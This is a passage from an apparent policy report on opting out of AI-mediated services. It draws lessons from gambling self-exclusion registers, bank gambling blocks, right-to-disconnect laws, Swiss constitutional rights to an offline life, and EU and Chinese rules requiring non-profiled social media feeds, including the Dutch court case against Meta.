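In Germany, OASIS also covers gambling halls, but enforcement often fails at the entrance. Meyer cites a study in which researchers sent test players into halls. Staff made no entry check in 16 percent of attempts, and 28 percent of halls let excluded testers play. Companies have little reason to be strict, since people with gambling problems account for around 60 percent of turnover in German casinos. German law also requires companies to exclude customers who show signs of addiction or excessive debt, yet companies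 and relatives initiated only 0.7 percent of exclusions in gambling halls.

### Whether exclusion helps

*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) reviewed 55 studies, 12 of them on voluntary self-exclusion. Several reported improvements. In one, problem gambling symptoms had eased after six months, though less among the fifth of participants who had tried to get around their exclusion. Tjernberg and colleagues interviewed 15 Spelpaus users, who described relief from gambling and a better quality of life.

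These results are weaker than they look. People tend to self-exclude when their gambling is at its worst, and many would have gambled less in the following months anyway. Gamstop registrations also vary with timing. During the 2026 World Cup, they typically fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day. Most of the studies have no control group, so they can't separate the effect of the register from the effect of having just lost a lot of money. They also rely mainly on self-reported gambling.

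A study of online poker players followed self-excluders for a year after their exclusions ended and compared them with similar players who had not self-excluded. Overall, the self-excluders spent less time and money on poker. But among heavier gamblers who had chosen exclusions of less than three months, spending was no lower than in the comparison group. Even careful matching does not account for the determination that led one group to self-exclude.

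Caillon and colleagues avoided that problem by randomly assigning at-risk online gamblers to a seven-day exclusion that they could not shorten. Riley and colleagues report that the exclusion did not change how much people gambled in the short term, though it reduced cravings and distorted beliefs about gambling. A week is much shorter than any period the four national registers offer, so the trial doesn't show whether a five-year exclusion works, but it suggests that a short break alone won't change a habit.

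### What went wrong in Australia

Eccles cites a survey in which only 33.5 percent of people who had bet in the past year knew about BetStop, Australia's gambling self-exclusion register. The law relies on betting companies to promote the register on their own websites and apps, even though it takes customers away from them. Predictably, some companies left out the link or made the notice hard to read.

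Users can name up to five support persons. The operator alerts them if the user tries to cancel or when the exclusion is about to end. Only about one in ten active users has named anyone. Of the users who did, 70 percent chose a lifetime exclusion, compared with 56 percent of the rest, and people who cancelled early were less likely to have a support person. This may be because the most determined people are more willing to tell a friend, but the pattern also fits the HIV-testing experiment in Malawi, where men kept appointments partly because someone was expecting them. Among users who knew about the option and declined it, 45 percent said they wanted to deal with their gambling privately.

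Self-exclusion can also fail when names don't match. BetStop's operator verifies a person's name, date of birth and address, but many betting companies accept a preferred name with either a date of birth or an address. If someone registers as "John" and bets as "Jon", the check may find no match. Some people exploit this. One self-excluded gambler lost more than A$70,000 after signing up with a different first name, email address and phone number. Nobody knows how common this is, although the regulator receives only 20 to 30 complaints a month about deliberate evasion.

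Companies also pay for the register according to how often they check it, so the most careful companies pay the most. Several told Eccles that this discourages frequent checks. Eccles kept the system, partly because nobody has good enough figures on market share to divide the costs another way.

ACMA's *Six wagering providers breach gambling self-exclusion rules* describes companies that broke the rules by letting excluded people open accounts or bet, or by sending them marketing. One of the six, Tabcorp, paid a penalty of A$112,680 and agreed to an outside review of how it verifies customers. The penalty was less than twice what the gambler with the changed name lost, so it is a mild deterrent for a large company.

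Australia's Parliament passed gambling reforms in August 2026. According to the Department of Infrastructure's *Gambling reforms 2026* (2026), most take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to wait three months after someone leaves BetStop before sending them inducements such as bonus bets. Eccles had recommended a stricter rule, under which companies couldn't send former users any marketing until they asked for it.

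The Department of Infrastructure's *Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill 2026 Bill overview* (2026) describes a draft from May, in which the government planned to fix the register itself. Companies would face penalties for submitting incomplete customer details when checking the register. The three-month minimum would also apply to returning users. People who wanted to cancel early would have to confirm their decision again after the seven days, and would stay excluded if they did nothing.

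The most original part of the reforms is AdStop, a new register that will let people opt out of gambling advertisements across all their online services at once. *Australia's gambling advertising reforms* (2026), a summary by the specialist advisory firm Senet, reports that the regulator has not yet decided how AdStop will work across platforms or what information people will have to give. Evans (2026) reports in *Australian government pushes last-minute opt-out gambling ad register despite inquiry warnings* that the government added AdStop to the bill at the last minute, despite warnings that it would be ineffective.

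### Bank blocks and loss limits

Banks can sometimes stop bets on sites that ignore a self-exclusion register. Most British banks offer a free block on gambling payments. Gamstop explains that the block uses merchant category codes, which identify the type of business taking a payment. When a customer turns the block on, the bank declines any card payment with a gambling code, whether or not the casino has a British licence.

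Customers can switch the block off at any time, but most banks then wait 48 or 72 hours before allowing gambling payments. The wait counters present bias in the same way as the pause before opening an app, and it is long enough for most urges to pass. The block fails if a casino uses the wrong code, and unlicensed casinos have an obvious reason to do so. It also covers only one card at a time, so the customer has to remember to block each one. Under Australia's reforms, banks and payment systems will also be able to stop payments to illegal operators without relying on the customer to set up a block (Australian Government, *Strongest ever gambling reforms passed*, 2026).

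Loss limits suit people who want to keep gambling but lose less. Hardly anyone sets one voluntarily; in a study of almost 50,000 gamblers that Riley and colleagues describe, 1.31 percent did. Heavy gamblers who set a limit cut their spending more than those who did not, but they may have been planning to cut down already. When another team sent messages about limits to users of Australian betting sites, 0.71 percent of recipients set a deposit limit, compared with 0.08 percent of users who received no message. A third study found that prompts led more people to set limits but did not reduce how much they gambled.

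Far more people set limits in the phone experiment, but a survey had guided them through it, whereas these gamblers had come to a betting site to bet. Riley and colleagues add that many gamblers think such tools are for people who already have a gambling problem.

Mandatory loss limits don't rely on persuading gamblers to sign up. In 2016 Norway's state-owned gambling company, Norsk Tipping, capped each customer's losses across its games at 20,000 kroner a month. Since 2023 the Australian state of Victoria has required people who play the machines at Melbourne's Crown casino to use a card and set their own loss limit. Norway's rule protects people who would never have asked for a limit, but it also binds those who can afford to lose more. Victoria's rule lets people set a limit too high to protect them.

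Either kind of limit requires a single count of each person's losses. Norsk Tipping can keep one because it runs so much of Norway's legal gambling. Håkansson and Åkesson note that when Sweden tried a policy that shut people out of a gambling company once they reached a maximum loss there, many gamblers at moderate or high risk played with other companies.

### What a register for AI services would need

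A gambling register depends on three things that already existed when governments set one up. Regulators have a list of companies, because each company needs a licence. The companies have to identify their customers, which in Australia is because of laws against money laundering. The register also has a definite event to block, such as a login or a bet.

No such list exists for AI, because in most countries a company needs no licence to offer a chatbot or a ranked feed. This is probably the easiest gap to fill. Australia's advertising rules apply to "online content services", which the draft bill defined broadly enough to include social media, streaming services, websites and apps, and the regulator could add or remove services. A law could define AI services in a similar way, or start with the largest. It would still miss small foreign services, the equivalent of offshore casinos, and models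 that people run on their own computers. These omissions would matter more for someone who misses a companion chatbot and might look for another than for someone who left ranked feeds because they dislike them.

Excluded users would be hard to identify because people can use many search engines and some chatbots without logging in. An account often requires only an email address, so anyone could get around an exclusion by opening a second one. Strict identity checks would prevent this, but they would be a heavy burden to impose for an exit few people may use, since everyone would have to prove who they are before searching the web, including people who don't want to join the register.

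Under the draft bill's advertising rules, a platform could show gambling advertisements only to people who had logged in, confirmed that they were adults and not opted out. Everyone else would see none, so people the platform failed to identify would still be protected. An AI register could follow the same principle by giving visitors who haven't logged in a plain list of links without an AI summary. Companies would resist this because it would turn off a feature they want people to use. Someone determined to break their own exclusion could also still do so with a second account.

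AdStop is a better model than BetStop in another respect, because it is meant to remove only the advertisements and let people keep the service. BetStop shuts people out of the whole service, but a gambler loses little apart from a pastime. People shut out of AI services in the same way could lose their search engine or their contact with friends. For ranking and summaries, a register could therefore record a preference that people may change at any time. A fixed period makes more sense for chatbots, because some users will want protection from their own later choices. Bank blocks could add little to either, since many AI services are free.

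The last requirement is an event that a company can detect. Starting a chatbot conversation is as easy to detect as logging in to an online casino. Ranking is less visible to the user, but the platform knows when it ranks a feed and could show a registered person a chronological one instead. There is no such event when AI-written material arrives through other people. An email provider can't tell that a colleague drafted an email with a chatbot, so it wouldn't know when to check the register.

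## The right to disconnect from work and to live offline

The right to disconnect lets employees ignore calls and messages from work outside their working hours. Thirteen EU countries had national rules on it in 2025, and most of those rules were newer than the pandemic, according to *Working anytime, anywhere* (Blanco Ameneiros, 2026), a study for Eurofound, the EU agency that researches working conditions.

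Right-to-disconnect laws address overwork rather than AI, but they provide the most common legal right to be out of reach. They differ in who has to act. France requires employers to negotiate a policy. Outside working hours, Australia lets workers refuse to respond, and Portugal forbids employers to contact them. Two Swiss cantons have gone further and written a right to live offline into their constitutions.

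### Negotiating, refusing and refraining

The French rule took effect on 1 January 2017. According to the law firm Soulier Avocats, a company's yearly talks with its unions must cover how employees can fully use their right to disconnect and how the company will regulate digital tools to protect rest, leave and family life. If the talks fail, the employer writes a charter after consulting staff representatives. The duty to negotiate applies to companies with more than 50 employees.

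Each company largely decides what the right contains. *The right to disconnect* (Pellerin, 2023) notes that some restrict messages at night, while others just offer training on why disconnecting matters. According to CMS's *Les obligations des entreprises face au droit à la déconnexion des salariés*, an employer who refuses to open talks risks a year in prison and a fine of €3,750, but the law sets no penalty for having no charter. The talks don't have to end in agreement, and Solidaires, a French union federation, complained that an employer could simply impose a well-meaning charter of its own. Older rules on rest have more force. Each breach of daily rest carries a fine of €1,500, according to a guidance sheet from CMVRH, a French government training body.

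Australian employees can refuse to monitor, read or respond to work-related contact outside their hours, unless the refusal is unreasonable, without waiting for their employer to adopt a policy. The right took effect on 26 August 2024, and a year later for small businesses. It covers messages from clients, suppliers and colleagues as well as from the employer. The Fair Work Commission's *Understanding the right to disconnect* (2024) lists factors that help determine whether a refusal is reasonable, including the reason for the contact, how disruptive it is, the employee's role and family circumstances, and whether the employee is paid to be available. A technician on paid standby would struggle to justify ignoring a call about a power cut, while a shop assistant could safely ignore a Sunday question about Monday's window display.

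If an employer and employee can't settle a dispute at work, either can take it to the Commission, the national workplace tribunal. It can order the employer not to discipline the employee for refusing contact, or order the employee to stop refusing. It can't award compensation, but breaking one of its orders can cost up to A$18,780, according to Mondaq's *The right to disconnect*. Australian law also calls this refusal a workplace right, so the general rules against punishing workers for using their rights apply, as the employment department, DEWR (2024), explains.

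In December 2021, Portugal's parliament gave employers a duty not to contact workers during their rest periods, except in cases of force majeure, meaning events beyond anyone's control. The duty is set out in Article 199-A of the Labour Code, in force since 1 January 2022. It protects all workers, whatever their job and whether or not they work remotely (ADCECIJA's *O Novo Dever de Abstenção de Contacto* (2022)). A breach is a serious administrative offence punishable by a fine. In July 2025, the labour inspectorate issued guidance that defines contact as any communication, or attempted communication, that interrupts a worker's rest, according to Enes Cabral's *Dever de Abstenção de Contacto* (2025).

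Suppose a manager phones an employee at ten in the evening about a report due next week. In Australia the call is legal, but the employee may ignore it. In Portugal the call is illegal. In France, whether the manager may call depends on what rules, if any, the company has agreed to or written down.

With a right to refuse after-hours contact, employees have to judge each time whether refusing is reasonable, and then face their manager in the morning. A duty on employers not to make contact spares employees that judgement, but it may also stop messages they would welcome, such as news that tomorrow's early shift is cancelled.

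### The Adelaide salon

The difference between the two designs decided the first substantive rulings on the Australian right, described in *First right to disconnect rulings clarify the bar for a contravention* (Smeaton, Head and MacDonald, 2026). Two apprentice hairdressers brought claims against the owner of an Adelaide salon. Ms Elliot said the owner often sent her TikTok and Snapchat videos out of hours, a few of them about work, and would be in a bad mood and ignore her if she hadn't replied by her next shift. Ms Kalleske said the calls and messages continued after she had supplied medical certificates and asked for privacy during urgent treatment. The owner also tried to reach Kalleske's mother.

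Both apprentices lost. The South Australian Employment Tribunal accepted that the contact was unpleasant and intrusive, but held that the right to disconnect is a right to ignore contact. Under Australia's awards, which set minimum conditions for each industry, an employer must not "directly or indirectly prevent" an employee from using the right (Mather, 2025, *Right to disconnect*). The tribunal found that the owner's disapproval had discouraged the apprentices from always disconnecting, but had not prevented them. Elliot had even resisted a request to look after the salon's phone over a long weekend, apparently without suffering for it.

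Smeaton and colleagues, who advise employers, think a case might be decided differently if ignoring messages had consequences for the employee. Such consequences are hard to prove, because a manager who gives someone fewer shifts can usually find another reason. Under Portugal's rule the apprentices would probably have had an easier case, since they would mainly have needed to show the messages.

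A right to ignore would be even weaker against AI mediation. An employee can leave an email unopened until morning, but people have often read the AI summary at the top of a search page before they think about whether they want it. A rule that companies may show summaries only when users ask for them would protect people better than a right to ignore them.

### Whether the laws change anything

Most of the evidence comes from surveys. Eurofound's *Right to disconnect* draws on a 2022 survey of employees in Belgium, France, Italy and Spain and a questionnaire sent to human resources managers. In companies with a right-to-disconnect policy, 92 percent of workers said their working hours fitted in well with family and other commitments, compared with 80 percent in companies without one. Workers without a policy also reported more health problems.

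These differences may have little to do with the policies. A company that treats its staff well is more likely to adopt a policy, and its staff would probably have been more content anyway. A one-time survey can't show whether the policy or the better treatment made the difference. It does show that a lot of out-of-hours contact continues despite the policies. More than 80 percent of the workers received work messages outside their hours in a typical week, although all four countries already had some legal right to disconnect. *Right to disconnect*, a summary of the findings by the Maltese union UHM, concludes that policies also need training, proper enforcement and joint monitoring by managers and employee representatives.

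France has the most encouraging national figures. Eight years after the law took effect, French employees were among the least likely in the EU to hear from work outside their hours, which Blanco Ameneiros treats as a sign that the law works. This is surprising because Pellerin cites a 2021 study by the cybersecurity firm Kaspersky and two partners which found that most French employers had no policy. More companies may have adopted one since. The law may also have changed what managers considered acceptable, even in companies that never wrote a charter. But a ranking of countries can't rule out other causes, such as changes in the kind of work people do.

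The economists Yuye Ding, Mark Ma and Zhuoying Niu studied OECD countries over ten years and found that right-to-disconnect laws improved employees' sense of work-life balance and raised company profits, according to Allwork.Space (2025), a news site about workplaces. Following countries over time is better than surveying them once because it accounts for lasting differences between them. But many of these laws arrived during or after the pandemic, when the spread of home working was also changing profits and employees' lives outside work. This makes the laws' effects hard to isolate, so the finding on profits in particular calls for caution.

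If the laws do reduce out-of-hours contact, workers could benefit considerably. According to Blanco Ameneiros, frequent contact of this kind is among the features of working time that most increase stress and mental strain and most harm work-life balance.

### When colleagues keep answering

Almost nine in ten workers in the Eurofound survey answered at least some of the messages they received outside their working hours. Some may have enjoyed it or wanted to clear their inbox, but people who would all prefer a quiet evening can also end up answering because the others do.

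Suppose two colleagues are competing for a promotion worth 10 units to the winner, and anyone who answers messages every evening loses 2 units. If both answer or both ignore the messages, each has an even chance of promotion. If only one answers, that person's chance rises to 80 percent and the other's falls to 20.

| | The other person ignores messages | The other person answers |
|---|---|---|
| You ignore messages | 5 | 2 |
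| You answer | 6 | 3 |

The numbers are the expected gains for "you". Answering is better by 1 unit whatever the other person does, so both people answer and get 3 each, although they would get 5 each if both ignored the messages.

A right to refuse doesn't solve this problem. It stops the manager from punishing a candidate for not replying, but not from being impressed by a quick reply, and when only one person can get the job, rewarding one candidate has the same effect as punishing the other. Portugal's rule works better here because if the manager sends nothing in the evening, neither candidate has anything to answer. But a duty that binds the employer probably doesn't cover two colleagues of equal rank who message each other about a project. According to Eurofound, almost three quarters of the workers in the survey said colleagues contacted them outside their hours on at least some days.

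Similar pressure keeps people on social media platforms that they would rather leave. It could also push people to use AI at work. If everyone else on a team reads AI summaries of meetings, someone who insists on the full notes will look slow, even if they have a legal right to refuse the summaries.

Some of the pressure to stay connected comes from employees themselves. *More governments are promising a 'right to disconnect'*, an article reposted by johansen.se, draws on a study of Australian academics and argues that psychology affects how well people can disconnect, even where the law gives them the right to.

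### Employers' objections and the EU proposal

Employers object most to rigid rules. CMS advises French companies to avoid a system that is too strict for staff whose contracts count days rather than hours, or for businesses that operate across borders. A midday call from a client in Montreal, for example, reaches Lyon in the evening. This is a reasonable objection to a blanket ban on contact, but a weaker one to the Australian law, because its reasonableness test can include an employee's role and the urgency of a call.

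Employers also worry about competitiveness, but the study of OECD countries gives some reason to doubt that the laws do much damage to it. Opponents also argue that general safety law already deals with stress at work. Williams Jimenez (2026) rejects this argument in *Parliament Has Spoken*, citing two European Commission reviews in which some member states considered those general duties insufficient. For small firms, Williams Jimenez favours simpler tools and advice before penalties, rather than an exemption.

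These arguments have delayed an EU law for years. The European Parliament called for a right to disconnect in January 2021, but it can't introduce a bill and has to ask the Commission for one. In 2022 European employers' and workers' organisations began negotiating an agreement on telework and disconnecting, and they were still negotiating in June 2023, according to the employers' organisation IOE. They didn't reach an agreement, and the Commission has since completed a formal two-stage consultation with both sides.

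If the EU legislates on a right to disconnect, it will now most likely do so through a quality jobs act, which the Commission planned for the end of 2026. *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026), a briefing by the Parliament's research service (EPRS), describes options on mental health at work that range from guidance to legislation. In October 2026 the Parliament voted by 413 to 210 for binding rules on stress and other psychological risks at work, and the Commission has three months to respond. According to Erne's *Burnout* (2026), the Parliament's demands include a stronger right to switch off and limits on surveillance by algorithms. Employers' groups, including BusinessEurope, the main European federation, wanted every reference to new EU legislation removed. Williams Jimenez warns that the Commission could still quietly drop the subject from the act.

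### A right to a life offline

In Switzerland, the cantons of Geneva and Neuchâtel have a right to a life offline that is not limited to work. It forms part of digital integrity, the idea that the law should protect people's existence in the digital world as it protects their bodies and minds. Article 21A of Geneva's constitution gives everyone the right to have their digital integrity safeguarded (Grand Conseil de Genève, *Loi constitutionnelle modifiant la constitution de la République et canton de Genève*, 2022). This includes protection against abusive processing of personal data, security in the digital space, a right to be forgotten and "le droit à une vie hors ligne", the right to a life offline.

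The proposal began in 2020 as a popular initiative by the liberal party PLR, which abandoned it because the pandemic made it hard to collect signatures. PLR deputies then introduced a bill with a single sentence on digital integrity. Zuber-Roy (2022) recounts in *Rapport de la commission des Droits de l'Homme (droits de la personne)* that the right to an offline life came from a government working group. More than nine in ten voters approved the article on 18 June 2023, according to a report from the neighbouring Canton de Vaud.

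Neuchâtel adopted almost the same text in its Article 10a. Voters approved it on 24 November 2024 by 40,817 to 3,789, or about 91.5 percent in favour, with a turnout of 32.8 percent (Conseil d'État de Neuchâtel). Every party supported the change except one, which abstained.

Zurich's initiative listed more rights, including a right to an offline life, a right not to be judged by a machine and a right not to be "monitored, measured and analysed". The cantonal government opposed it. A parliamentary committee rejected it unanimously, but a majority of the committee backed a milder counterproposal, and in May 2025 the full parliament did the same. The Green Liberals supported the counterproposal because they wanted public services to be digital first, with non-digital access guaranteed at all times (GLP Kanton Zürich, *Gegenvorschlag zur Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»*,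 2025). Voters rejected both texts on 30 November 2025 (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, 2025). The Zurich government's arguments against the initiative may explain part of the contrast with Neuchâtel, where voters heard little organised opposition.

### What the state owes people who stay offline

Members of a Geneva committee had different things in mind when they discussed offline life. A Socialist deputy recalled people who couldn't complete an official procedure without a mobile phone or a printer at home. A deputy from the right-wing UDC wanted people to be able to escape electromagnetic waves. Nicolas Fournier, a government official, gave a narrower reading, in which people should be able to disconnect from the internet for a time and still deal with public services in another way.

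The Grand Conseil de Neuchâtel's *Intégrité numérique* (2024), a report by the canton's legislative committee, is more specific. It states that public employees must not face abusive demands outside their working hours. This right to disconnect covers only the canton's own staff. The report also states that residents must be able to deal with the administration offline and reach a human being there. In practice, this means keeping counters, paper forms and telephone lines available, and the committee expected the cost of non-digital procedures to continue.

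The right to human contact is the part of the Swiss right that would most help someone avoiding AI mediation. The committee's report says that the proposal doesn't directly address AI and that AI might need separate treatment. But a tax office that put a chatbot on its website would still have to let residents deal with a person. The right would also make it easier to give up the internet, because people who did so would keep access to public services. Residents still wouldn't know whether the official at the counter had used AI to prepare the answer.

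It is doubtful that either article adds much in practice. Neither came with an implementing law, and Neuchâtel's committee expected no new legislation in the short term. Geneva's government said it didn't intend to revolutionise the way the state works. At the time, no case law defined digital integrity, so judges would have little guidance. Neuchâtel's data protection commissioner expected the article to draw attention to real concerns but not to resolve them much better than existing law. The commissioner pointed out that only 1.8 full-time posts were available to check how all the cantonal and local authorities handle data. Some deputies feared the article would make people feel safer than they were.

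The right is weakest against private platforms. Neuchâtel's article applies only between the canton and its residents, because Swiss federal law governs how companies process data. A canton can keep its own service counters open, but its constitution gives residents no claim to an unranked Instagram feed or against a bank that closes its branches. Zurich's government made the same point against the initiative there, saying it raised false expectations about relations between private parties.

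Jean-Pierre Pasquier, who presented the Geneva bill, told the committee that companies use data and AI to influence consumers and manipulate elections, which is close to the worry behind a right to leave AI mediation. When a deputy asked what a canton could do about the American technology giants, he conceded that it couldn't do much, but he hoped the federal constitution would one day include digital integrity.

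Federal politicians have so far declined to add the right to the Swiss constitution. In 2023 a majority in parliament rejected a proposal to do so, judging existing law sufficient, Swissinfo reports. Legal scholars disagree about whether existing law is enough. Florence Guillaume argues that the digital world has its own rules and dynamics and needs a new right. Pascal Mahon, who advised Geneva's working group, thinks the existing right to life and personal freedom already covers most violations. Even a federal article might not bind platforms directly, since constitutional rights mainly bind the state. Parliament would probably still have to pass an ordinary law setting out what companies must offer people who want to leave.

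## Social media feeds without personalised ranking

European Union law gives people a claim against social media companies, which Geneva's constitution does not. Since 2023, the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't depend on what they have learned about the user. China has had a similar rule since 2022. Both rules let people turn off personalised ranking and keep using the app, so they lose much less than they would by quitting.

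### How ranking works

A recommender system, the software behind a ranked feed, typically works in three steps. It collects candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from strangers. It predicts how likely this user is to like, answer or share each one. Then it combines the predictions into a score and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. A very simple version would be:

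score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply)

Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight that the company chooses. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A cousin's holiday photo has a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A stranger's angry post about immigration has a 5 percent chance of a like and a 4 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45. Although the user is four times as likely to like the photo, the stranger's post comes first, whether or not anyone at the company has an opinion on immigration.

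Real systems use many more predictions, and outsiders can rarely examine them. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom says in its court summons against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that the workings of the company's ranking are largely secret.

A non-profiled feed does not use personal predictions. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, explains in a complaint against Meta that neither the content nor the order of such a feed depends on the user's online behaviour. The usual version shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. A list of the most popular videos in a country could also qualify, because everyone there would see the same list. Software would still rank that list, so the right covers only personalised ranking.

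### The European and Chinese off switches

Article 38 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large platforms and search engines to provide "at least one option" without profiling for each of their recommender systems. It covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company with separate systems for its main feed and short videos must therefore offer an alternative for each, though the personalised feed can remain the default.

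Two other articles govern the switch itself, and EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), from a European association of digital rights groups, explains how they fit together. Under Article 27(3), users must be able to change their choice at any time, using a control they can reach directly and easily from where the ranked posts appear. Article 25 prohibits obstructive design. According to an introductory passage of the DSA, this includes practices that impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a regulator doesn't have to prove what a company intended. Graff's account of wrongful influence doesn't require proof of intent either.

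In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) also says that platforms should present the profiled and non-profiled options equally, without nudging people towards profiling, and should limit the data they collect while the non-profiled option is on. Companies that break the DSA risk fines of up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act*.

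YouTube is an example of how a company can provide the option and still make it unattractive. EDRi examined the service in February 2026 and found that users could get non-profiled recommendations only by turning off YouTube History, which lists the videos they have watched, and losing the records already stored there. The account setup screens didn't mention that non-profiled recommendations existed or how to get them, but they did warn that turning off the history would affect recommendations in other Google products. EDRi complained to the Belgian regulator in March 2026. If EDRi's account is right, most of the disadvantage of opting out comes from Google's decision to tie profiled recommendations to the viewing history, an unrelated function.

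China's rule is broader as written. Article 17 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) applies to providers of any size. They must let users either refuse targeting based on their personal characteristics or conveniently switch off algorithmic recommendation, and they must stop recommending at once when a user switches it off. Users can also delete the tags that a provider uses to target them, such as an interest in football. The provisions cover search filters and systems that generate content as well as feeds, so Article 17 might apply to some AI summaries.

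The maximum fine is only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), unless another law sets a different penalty. Officials can also temporarily stop a provider from publishing new information, which would probably deter a large platform more. *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, a Chinese commentary on the website of the American think tank CSIS, noted that common apps had quietly added an off switch before the rule took effect.

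The same provisions require platforms to promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in lists of trending searches. Someone who switches off personalisation therefore still sees a selection that reflects the state's preferences. In Pettit's terms, the switch reduces the company's power over that person but does little to reduce the government's.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

The most detailed test of the European switch came from a private lawsuit. Facebook and Instagram already offered non-profiled feeds, but Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that Meta hid the option behind a logo. People who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages. On Facebook, the option was unhelpfully named "Feeds". The apps returned to the ranked feed whenever a user reopened them or moved between sections.

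Meta refused to change this, and talks failed, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Bits of Freedom then brought summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases, because a Dutch parliamentary election was coming up on 29 October 2025. According to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026), Bits of Freedom argued that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why.

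On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken Articles 27(3) and 38. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that people actively select a non-profiled feed, so it did not accept that moving to another part of the app was a deliberate decision to undo that choice. The court also reasoned that asking people to choose again at every visit "leads to choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

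The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice last, including after a user closes the app. Meta also had to make the switch easy to reach on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's home page on Android phones, and in the short-video section of both platforms. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it did not comply, up to €5 million.

Meta had argued that any order should end with the election, and that it would need at least six to twelve months to comply. Fabbri points out that the two arguments together meant Meta would never have to comply. The work actually took about three months.

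Even so, the old switch was still in place when Dutch people voted. On 28 October, the day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the order until the end of the year. It accepted that the changes affected the core of both systems and needed testing, privacy checks and approval from Apple and Google, and that a temporary fix would have saved little time and carried greater risks. This was a reasonable view of the engineering.

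Meta said it had made the changes on 6 January 2026, except for about 4 percent of users, who would have to wait until mid-March while it fixed bugs. Before the appeal hearing, it withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, saying it would contest that finding in full proceedings. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days of disobeying the order, up from 50, and would then owe nothing more under it. Fines under the DSA could be far larger, but they depend on a regulator taking action.

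Bits of Freedom didn't get everything it wanted. The appeal judges thought people would recognise the small downward arrow that opens Instagram's menu of feeds. They also didn't rule on the features that disappear when someone chooses the non-profiled feed, because the group had not attached a claim to them. The order therefore makes that feed easier to find and keep, but people who choose it can still lose those features.

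It was also hard to check whether Meta had obeyed. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes months of testing in which different people saw different versions of the apps. Meta releases changes in stages and tests variants on separate groups of users, so the testers couldn't easily tell whether they had found a bug, an experiment or a breach of the order. By August 2026, Meta appeared to be following all the orders. CETEP's *Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* (2026) describes a similar problem with the yearly audits that the DSA requires, which can't track how a recommender system changes between them.

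The case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which will decide whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The order covers only Dutch users, and Fabbri thinks a victory for Meta could return them to the version used in the rest of the EU. Meta says the European Commission and other European regulators should handle the issue. According to the official gazette, Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government told parliament that the ruling did not create a stricter national standard and that the EU's Court of Justice has final authority on the DSA.

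### How many people switch

There seems to be no public figure for how many people choose a non-profiled feed. According to Fabbri, the European Commission invited bids in August 2025 for research that would cover how often users switch.

Sceptics expect few people to choose a feed without personalised ranking. The Diplomat's *Understanding China's Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) predicted that the overwhelming majority of people in China would leave recommendations on, either because they liked them or to avoid the effort of turning them off. In August 2026, Meta agreed to let Americans under 18 have a non-personalised feed as part of a $17 billion settlement with 48 states. Netkwesties' *Meta betaalt miljarden in Trump-land en past apps aan*, a Dutch article on the settlement, cites the researcher Helen Vossen, who expects this option to make little difference because users prefer the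 algorithm.

These forecasts may be right, but low uptake would be hard to interpret. Until January 2026, a Dutch user who chose the chronological feed could be back on the ranked one the next day without having asked for it, so counting the people on each feed would have missed many who had tried to leave the ranked one. Low use of phone time limits was similarly hard to interpret, since few people used them until a survey guided them through the process. High uptake can also be misleading. Under the American settlement, parents can make the chronological feed the default, which would increase its use without showing that teenagers want it.

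The Dutch order offers an unusual chance to separate the effect of design from users' preferences. In the Netherlands, a user's choice of feed now lasts, while in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, no such court order protects it. If a much larger share of Dutch users were on the non-profiled feed, the old design would probably explain much of the difference. Meta has the figures for this comparison, and the Commission could ask for them.

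### Chronological feeds around the 2020 election

Researchers can study a feed's effects by assigning people to it at random instead of waiting for them to choose it. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. They moved some of the 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who had agreed to take part to a chronological feed.

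Switching to a chronological feed reduced the time people spent on both platforms. On Facebook, participants with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time than those who kept the ranked feed. The ranked group used the site 73 percent more than the average American user, and the chronological group used it 37 percent more.

On both platforms, people with the chronological feed also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Despite these changes, the researchers found no significant change in political polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

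Most participants had presumably used a ranked feed for years, so the study tested only what happens when people leave one.

### Turning the ranking on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a seven-week experiment on X that tested both switching personalised ranking on and switching it off. They paid nearly 5,000 people to stay on their assigned feed, and worked without X's cooperation, so the company had no control over the design.

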